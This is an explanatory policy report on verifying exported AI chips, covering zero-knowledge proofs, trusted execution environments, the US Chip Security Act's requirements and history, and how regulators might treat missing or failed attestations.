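A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A simple example is proving knowledge of a secret number *x*. The prover publishes *y* = *g*^*x*, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic makes it impractical to work back to *x*. The two parties then exchange three messages:

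1. The prover picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *g*^*k*.
2. The verifier sends a random number *c*.
3. The prover replies with *s* = *k* + *cx*.

The verifier checks that

*g*^*s* = *t* × *y*^*c*

This works because *g*^(*k* + *cx*) equals *g*^*k* × (*g*^*x*)^*c*. The random *k* hides *x* in the reply. Someone who did not know *x* could prepare a correct answer for one value of *c*, but would almost certainly receive a different one. DAA uses proofs like this to show that a chip has a credential.

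Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had shown by 1991 that zero-knowledge proofs exist for any statement that a computer could check quickly if it saw the evidence. Sadeghi and Stüble use this result to hide an ordinary attestation report. The owner proves that it has a valid signed report containing the regulator's nonce and a valid property certificate for the same configuration, without showing either document. The chip needs no changes, and the regulator can check the proof itself, so it does not have to trust the software that made it.

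The same approach could cover both rules in the example. The company would collect the usual 10,000 reports and put them in a hidden table, with a row for each GPU's report and its group. It would then send the regulator a single proof of four statements:

1. Every row contains a valid GPU signature on the regulator's nonce.
2. Every registered GPU appears exactly once.
3. Every firmware hash is on the approved list.
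4. No group has more than 2,000 GPUs.

The regulator would see neither the table nor the number of groups. But the fourth statement needs more than cryptography. If the group numbers came from the owner's management software, the owner could list one group of 4,000 as two and still produce a valid proof. The hidden table would have to include signed evidence of how the GPUs are connected, or of which ones share encryption keys, and today's GPUs do not provide enough of this evidence.

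The second statement would also fail almost every day, because some GPUs are always broken. The company could instead publish the serial numbers of the missing GPUs and prove the statements for the rest. This would suit export control better than DAA pseudonyms, because BIS would learn immediately which chips were missing and nobody would have to keep a sealed list.

The cost depends on how much calculation the proof has to cover. Checking signatures and counting groups is a modest task compared with training a model. For training itself, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, cite a figure of about 15 minutes for a single iteration of VGG11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, a run of 100,000 iterations would need

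100,000 × 15 minutes ≈ 2.9 years

of proving. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore a plausible way to check configuration, but not yet a practical way to check what a large training run did.

### Running the check inside a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can produce a similar result faster. The company and the regulator agree on a small public program that applies the four checks, and the company runs it on the reports inside the TEE. The TEE signs the program's hash, the nonce and the answer, and the table stays inside. Petrie and Aarne describe automated checks of this kind as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof. If checking one report took a millisecond, the program would check 10,000 in ten seconds.

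Using a trusted execution environment (TEE) requires the regulator to trust the processor's maker and the physical security of a machine in the owner's building, which a purely mathematical proof would not. Hosting the TEE at a neutral site could reduce the physical security problem, and this is possible because the program needs only the reports, not the GPUs themselves. The owner would then have to worry about whether the neutral site could read its data.

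#### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for a related problem. An AI developer wants to keep its model secret, and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to answer them. Their system works in three stages:

1. If the full model is too large for the TEE, the developer compresses it there, and the TEE attests that the small version came from the original.
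2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a new TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes only the score, with hashes of the model and the test, in a transparency log.
3. When someone later uses the model, another TEE attests that it is running the one that received that score.

An export regulator could also use the second stage to keep its own data secret from the company, such as a list of GPUs it suspects are stolen. The TEE could compare that list with the company's table and report any matches to the regulator.

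The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on processors rented from Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the weights to four bits each to fit them in memory. They asked the model 500 questions from each of three tests.

| Setup | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on a processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
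| GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the CPU without a TEE. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and they expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The compressed model also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 51.4 per cent against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on the GPU.

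One proposal is to run an audit on trusted execution environments (TEEs) from several makers so that each party can choose which to trust. But every extra TEE holds another copy of the secrets, and a flaw in any TEE could leak the model.

#### PAL\*M

Chantasantitam and colleagues' system combines an Intel processor with TDX and an H100 GPU in confidential mode. It can attest training, fine-tuning and testing as well as a model's answers. Software in the protected virtual machine hashes all of a task's inputs and outputs and adds the GPU's attestation, and the processor signs the package. A developer could prove that it had trained a certain model on a certain dataset while disclosing only the hashes of both.

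Training data presented a difficulty, because it is often too large for protected memory and has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could change it after the system had hashed it. The system therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would give a different result each time with ordinary hashing. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead multiply the hashes together, after attaching each record's position in the dataset:

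dataset hash = H(record 1 ‖ 1) × H(record 2 ‖ 2) × …

The order of multiplication does not affect the product, but replacing a record or swapping two of them does.

The next table shows how much longer tasks took with these measurements when the data stayed on disk. The baseline is a machine already in confidential mode, so the figures exclude the slowdown from that mode itself.

| Task | Model size | Extra time |
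|---|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | No model | 60% |
| Training | 124 million parameters | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 1–2% |
| Testing on MMLU | 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 8–13% |
| Answering one question | 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 84–198% |
| Answering 50 questions in a session | 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 4–13% |

A single answer is slow because the system has to hash the entire model first. With the largest model, this raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. In a longer session, the system hashes the model only once. Producing the signed evidence took about a second in every case.

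These overheads would be acceptable for many purposes, but the prototype used one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines, the kind most regulators care about, to future work. They also exclude physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. A Tamarin analysis confirmed that the protocol is secure under those assumptions, but an export regulator could not safely make them about the machine's owner.

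### How much TEEs can contribute to monitoring

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) assesses whether TEEs could show that an owner's declarations about its computing are accurate, complete and compliant with the agreed policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed a treaty to restrict advanced AI, published the paper in June 2026. Gloria Z wrote it as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

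She thinks TEEs could help a good deal with accuracy and policy, if the measurements cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. She cites an audit in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that incomplete measurements had caused vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's private AI system. In the cloud company's case, the limit of 2,000 GPUs might be in a settings file that the TEE did not measure. The company could then change the limit to 20,000 and still get a genuine signature from the approved program.

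Completeness is much harder, because a TEE attests only its own work. The owner could start a second virtual machine on the same server and run something undeclared there. Gloria Z calculates what this could mean for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner concealed 1 per cent of the capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, after

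10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Closing this gap would require evidence from outside the TEE, such as power readings, surprise memory tests or reruns of a random sample of the declared work. Some of that evidence conflicts with privacy. For example, performance counters could reveal undeclared work, but researchers have used them to extract secrets from a TEE.

She sees no settled solution to this accounting problem, or to the power of the few companies that create or certify the chips' keys. Under a treaty, a government might pressure a domestic chipmaker to certify false keys, and inspectors have few ways to examine how the company makes its chips.

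Gloria Z is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Apple, Google and WhatsApp are already building private AI services on TEEs because customers want them, so regulators would not have to pay for all the development or force it on reluctant companies. An auditor could use much the same procedure as a customer's phone to check that a service applies the agreed safeguards. The auditor would not need to read anyone's conversations, so governments would have less excuse for mass surveillance. She expects continued testing to fix many of the security flaws, and points to open chip designs such as Caliptra as a first step toward solving the problem of trusting manufacturers.

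Ansari also sides with the optimists in thinking, like Petrie and Aarne, that the hardware only needs to make tampering evident. He compares this with the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material.

Commercial demand may not take the technology far enough, though. Ansari concedes in *Gloria Z* that a company gains little from protecting its service against a determined government. His second study, *Beyond Training* (2026), examines 20 ways to govern AI models in use. Companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them in production, but he rates none of the 20 as adequate against an operator with the resources of a powerful state.

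That is less of a problem for routine export checks, since most neoclouds are ordinary companies that want to keep buying chips. BIS could reasonably accept a TEE's output from such a company, with occasional inspections. BIS should ask for more evidence if it suspects that a government is helping the company.

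## The Chip Security Act and the response to a missing or failed attestation

A signed report is of little use to BIS unless the chip's owner must provide it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department require some form of checking as a condition of exporting AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the attached measures had undergone "minimal changes". By 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or passed the package.

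The most recent full text of the Act is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the Act's original sponsors, proposed adding the Act to the House's version of the defence bill.

### What the June text would require

The bill covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic, so it would not provide the switch reports that a regulator needs to map a cluster. It applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover a GPU already in a data centre abroad until that GPU crossed a border or was transferred.

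The Chip Security Act would require each covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to a destination of concern. The text gives Commerce four options.

| Option | Who or what provides the evidence | Does the chip have to sign anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | People who visit the approved site | No |
| Periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for | A company with a US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable | No |
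| Location checks by a trusted server | A timed reply | Unspecified, but a dishonest owner could fake an unsigned reply |
| Any other mechanism that gives "significant confidence" | Commerce decides | Only if Commerce requires it |

In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement, not a report signed by a chip. An earlier draft posted by the House Rules Committee used the clearer word "certifications". Under the June text, a US company's statement would count only if the company kept secure and continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

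An exporter could therefore comply without any remote attestation. Commerce may also vary the requirement by region and company. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but demand signed location checks from a little-known neocloud in Southeast Asia.

Audits also have weaknesses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. She says she has no legal background, but the objection is sound. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial in favour of the bill, describes a case in which smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse. The dummies could not have signed a nonce, so an attestation check could have caught a fraud that an inspector who only counted boxes might have missed.

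#### Deadlines

The table shows what the time limits would mean if the Act became law on 20 December 2026.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule, and exports must have a mechanism | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
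| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the study | 20 December 2030 |

If Commerce took all the time it is allowed, exporters might not see the final rule until the day they had to comply with it. The initial requirement also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. An exporter could use that phrase to argue against signed location checks, since nobody has published a large test of them.

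#### Reporting and enforcement

Under the June text of the bill, the final rule "may include" a duty to report. The Standard describes the bill more strongly, as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect diversion. If Commerce included the duty, it would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, once people had had a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. It would also cover evidence of tampering. Commerce would decide what counted as reasonable and who had to report.

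The duty to report is probably the most important choice in the bill for attestation. Without it, a chipmaker could keep a customer's failed checks to itself. BIS could still ask about them, because the bill lets Commerce verify where chips are and who owns them, and require companies to provide information for a central record. But Commerce does not have to keep that record, and BIS would need some reason to ask about a particular customer.

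A violation of the Chip Security Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of this kind. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Commerce could waive requirements that harmed American competitiveness, but only if it found that they conflicted with national security and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before waiving a requirement.

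### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Huizenga and several colleagues introduced a matching bill in the House. Later versions gave the Commerce Department more time and more options.

| Version | Time allowed | Mechanism | Duty to report to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Must verify location | Licence holders must report |
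| August 2025, draft amendment | 1 year | Must permit location verification | Licence holders must notify |
| March 2026, House committee | 1 year | Audits, location checks or other options | Final rule must include one |
| June 2026, draft amendment | 1 year | Audits, location checks or other options | Final rule may include one |

The definition of a mechanism was very broad from the start. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress covers any security mechanism based on software, firmware, hardware or physical protection, and lists no examples. But according to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*, a page that tracks the House bill, Commerce would have had to require mechanisms that verified location. The House Rules Committee's August draft (2025) kept that condition. By March 2026, an audit could be enough to meet the requirement.

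The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The committee's chairman argued that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga offered his amendment in June, and the House passed its defence bill in July, mostly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

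The Senate's version had stalled, but a scandal at Nvidia gave the chip bills new momentum in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the scandal arose from reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and says it complies with the law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the final package.

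### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The association and other industry groups had asked in July 2025 for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

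It is fair to call signed location checks untested on thousands of GPUs with dishonest owners, but it is harder to defend calling the Chip Security Act infeasible, because the bill would also accept an audit.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, gave a different account in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, and no document supports his account, but Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it more believable. Even if Foster is right, locating chips is much easier when customers cooperate than when they want to deceive Nvidia.

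The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argues that location checks could weaken the security of systems that depend on the chips. The risk depends largely on the design. A GPU that signs a nonce adds little risk, but a program with extensive access to the server and a permanent outside connection would give attackers another target. The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

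Trade groups also warn that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The H20 episode suggests this concern is reasonable, though buyers with no good alternative to Nvidia may accept tracking anyway.

On cost, Georgetown's CSET concluded in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest of the bill's options. Infobae relays this finding from *MIT Technology Review*, which also considered signals the hardest option to evade. Other estimates suggest the same ranking. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that a BIS employee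 costs $240,000 a year, so $2.5 million would pay for about ten inspectors. If they worked in pairs and each pair visited one site a week for 40 weeks, they could make

5 pairs × 40 weeks = 200 visits a year

before travel costs. The servers could check every connected GPU every day.

But the price of the servers does not include the work of following up failed checks. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more full-time staff at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031, to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Investigating thousands of failed checks a year would add a lot to that work.

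### What a failed check can mean

Most failures will have ordinary causes, and the kind of failure is a useful clue to which.

| What BIS sees | Innocent cause | Suspicious cause | Evidence that helps to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU does not reply | It is broken, in repair or retired | Someone has sold it | A repair centre's receipt, or the GPU itself |
| A whole site does not reply | A power or network outage | The owner has moved the GPUs or blocked the checks | The network provider's records, or a visit |
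| The firmware does not match | An update is in progress, or an old driver does not recognise a repair | The owner has loaded a version that BIS no longer accepts | A new report after the update, or a diagnostic test |
| A certificate has expired | Somebody forgot to renew it | Very little by itself | The expiry date, and whether other owners have the same problem |
| The location reply is slow | Congestion or a longer network route | The GPU is farther away than the owner claims | Repeated checks from several servers |
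| The signature is invalid | A damaged message or a fault in the verifier | Someone has altered or invented the report | A second verifier's check of the same report |

BIS should first rule out its own mistakes. If GPUs in 20 countries fail attestation within the same minute, the cause is probably an expired certificate or a faulty reference file, and asking thousands of customers for explanations would waste everyone's time.

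Evidence from a third party should count for more than evidence from the owner. An owner can write a maintenance log after the event, and a photograph of a dead GPU may show a different GPU from the one in question. A receipt from the manufacturer's repair centre is harder to invent, especially if the centre records the serial number and tells BIS directly. Retired GPUs need third-party evidence too. A recycler that BIS trusts could confirm that it destroyed a particular board, and BIS could then mark that GPU as retired in the register.

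Smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. BIS would therefore need a deadline for each GPU's first report, perhaps 60 days after shipment. An honest buyer might miss the deadline because a new data centre was still waiting for electricity, but could show an inspector the GPUs in storage.

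### How many failures would be real

Suppose BIS checks 100,000 GPUs every day. Fifty have been diverted and always fail. Of the rest, 0.1 per cent fail on any given day for innocent reasons. BIS would see

99,950 × 0.001 ≈ 100 innocent failures

and 50 real ones. Only a third of the 150 failures would therefore involve a diverted GPU, and if BIS accused every owner, it would be wrong twice as often as it was right.

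The proportion of failures that come from diverted GPUs depends heavily on how common diversion is. With five diverted GPUs, it would be about 5 per cent, and with 1,000, about 91 per cent. BIS does not know how many GPUs have been diverted, so it can't tell from the failure rate alone how suspicious to be of a failure.

An obvious remedy is to wait for two failures in a row. If innocent failures are independent from one day to the next, the number of honest GPUs that fail twice is

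99,950 × 0.001² ≈ 0.1

or about one false alarm every ten days. All 50 diverted GPUs would still fail, so almost every alarm would be real.

A GPU that is broken today will probably still be broken tomorrow. If 90 per cent of the GPUs that fail innocently on one day also fail on the next, an innocent failure lasts ten days on average, and waiting helps much less.

| Daily failures in a row before an alarm | Honest GPUs flagged if failures are independent | Honest GPUs flagged if 90% of failures continue | Share of alarms that are real in the 90% case |
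|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90 | 36% |
| 7 | Practically none | 53 | 48% |
| 14 | Practically none | 25 | 66% |
| 30 | Practically none | 5 | 91% |

If BIS waited 30 days to respond to a missing or failed attestation, it would avoid most false alarms but would give a smuggler a month to move the chips and close the shell company. It would do better to repeat the check within hours, to rule out a brief network fault, and start asking questions if the problem persists.

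Long outages reduce the workload because a GPU that keeps failing doesn't need a new case each day. If the same GPUs keep failing, only about ten of the 100 innocent failures on a given day are new. BIS would then open about 3,650 cases a year for innocent failures, or one a day for each of the ten extra employees if they did nothing else. Automatic repair records could settle many of these cases.

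Diverted chips also tend to go missing in groups. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. If the 50 diverted GPUs belonged to one customer and the 100 innocent failures were spread across many customers, one visit could resolve a third of the day's cases. A customer with 1,000 GPUs would normally have about one failure a day, so 50 at once must have a common cause.

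That common cause could still be innocent, since one faulty power supply can take a whole rack offline. If the GPUs come back online, they can sign a new nonce and respond to a timed challenge, which may be enough to resolve the case. If they still don't respond, their failing together is a good reason to inspect that customer first.

### A graded response

IAPS suggests using timed checks first, then following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. BIS could extend this into a timetable that gives owners time to fix a genuine fault but doesn't let them stall indefinitely. The limits below are only examples.

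| Time since first failure | What BIS does | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Repeats the check with new nonces and looks for a fault in the verifier | Nothing is required |
| Day 2 | Sends a notice with the failed result | Restore the connection or explain within seven days |
| Day 9 | Accepts the explanation or asks for more evidence | Provide repair records or show the GPU by live video |
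| By day 21 | Inspects the site if the case is still open | Produce the GPU or its remains |
| After a refused or failed inspection | Holds new shipments for up to 30 days | Contest the hold within a week |
| By the end of the hold | Lifts it or starts action against the licence | Request a hearing |

BIS should act faster if 500 new GPUs disappear together or a report shows signs of forgery. It could send an inspector within days and hold shipments immediately, because a short hold is easy to reverse and chips sent to a smuggler are usually hard to recover. A fine or the loss of a licence should require stronger evidence, because either does lasting harm to an honest company.

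US law already makes it easier for BIS to hold up a new licence than to impose a penalty. The Congressional Budget Office notes that licence applications for these chips carry no presumption of approval, so BIS could delay a new licence without proving that the customer had broken the law. But a civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Huizenga's text would apply a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so Commerce would have to write a useful appeals process into its own regulations. At a minimum, an owner should receive the failed report and the reason it failed, and be able to ask a second verifier to check it. The owner should also be able to request an early inspection, and a hold should expire unless BIS renews it and gives reasons. A foreign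 owner might not hold the US licence, so the regulations should let both the owner and the exporter appeal.

Fixed deadlines would also make outside pressure easier to detect. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Congress could check such claims more easily if BIS had to record a decision and its reasons at each stage.

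### How nuclear inspectors treat a gap

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with failures of monitoring equipment for decades. Its inspectors seal containers of nuclear material and install cameras in storage areas so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. They call the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

If a camera fails, the IAEA looks for the cause and examines other evidence, such as an intact seal, rather than assuming that someone has taken the nuclear material. If that evidence is not enough, inspectors count or measure the material again. For material that is difficult to reach, the agency may use two independent monitoring systems so that one keeps recording if the other fails. BIS could similarly combine timed checks with tamper-evident seals on racks.

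The IAEA also sets goals in advance for how quickly it should detect a diversion. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. BIS could likewise allow less time for 5,000 missing Blackwell GPUs, which could train a large model, than for one missing H100.

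A new count does not always make up for a gap in monitoring. Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them, but they did not know how many it had made while production was unmonitored. An export register largely avoids this problem for chips, because BIS knows which GPUs should exist. A new challenge can show that they are all present today, but not what they did during the gap.

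The IAEA and BIS differ most in their access to sites. States accept IAEA inspections under treaties, and the agency can report a refusal to the UN Security Council. BIS has no general right to enter a private data centre in Malaysia. It would need the host government's cooperation, or a condition in the export licence or sales contract that requires the owner to admit inspectors.

### Should silence count as a violation?

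A strict rule would treat every missing report as a violation. Smugglers could not escape consequences by unplugging the GPU, and BIS would not have to prove why a chip had stopped reporting.

But at the failure rate in the example, an honest company with 10,000 GPUs would commit about ten violations every day. BIS could not punish them all, so it would have to choose which companies to punish, and owners would have little reason to take the rule seriously. If BIS instead allowed for broken GPUs by ignoring failures in up to 0.1 per cent of a fleet, someone could divert 100 chips from a fleet of 100,000 without exceeding the limit.

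Treating a missing attestation only as a reason to inspect is fairer, but it works only if BIS has enough inspectors and they can enter the site. A dishonest owner could keep making excuses while the chips were already in another country.

The better rule is to require the owner to account for a chip when its attestation is missing. The owner would be in violation only if it failed to produce the GPU, or reliable evidence of what happened to it, by a deadline. A broken GPU or a failed network connection would not itself be a violation. This rule puts the burden on the party that had possession of the chip, and it fits the June text's reference to a reasonable time for verification or repair. BIS could set shorter deadlines where diversion is common and for owners who have missed earlier deadlines.

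Even this rule would do little against a shell company that doesn't care about its next licence. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This resembles the operating licences that CNAS proposed in 2024. Depending on how Congress wrote the bill, a chip that didn't verify its licence could lose some or all of its usefulness, so enforcement would no longer depend on finding the smuggler. But an outage at the licensing service could also stop honest customers' work, and foreign governments would have a much stronger reason to describe the system as an American kill switch.
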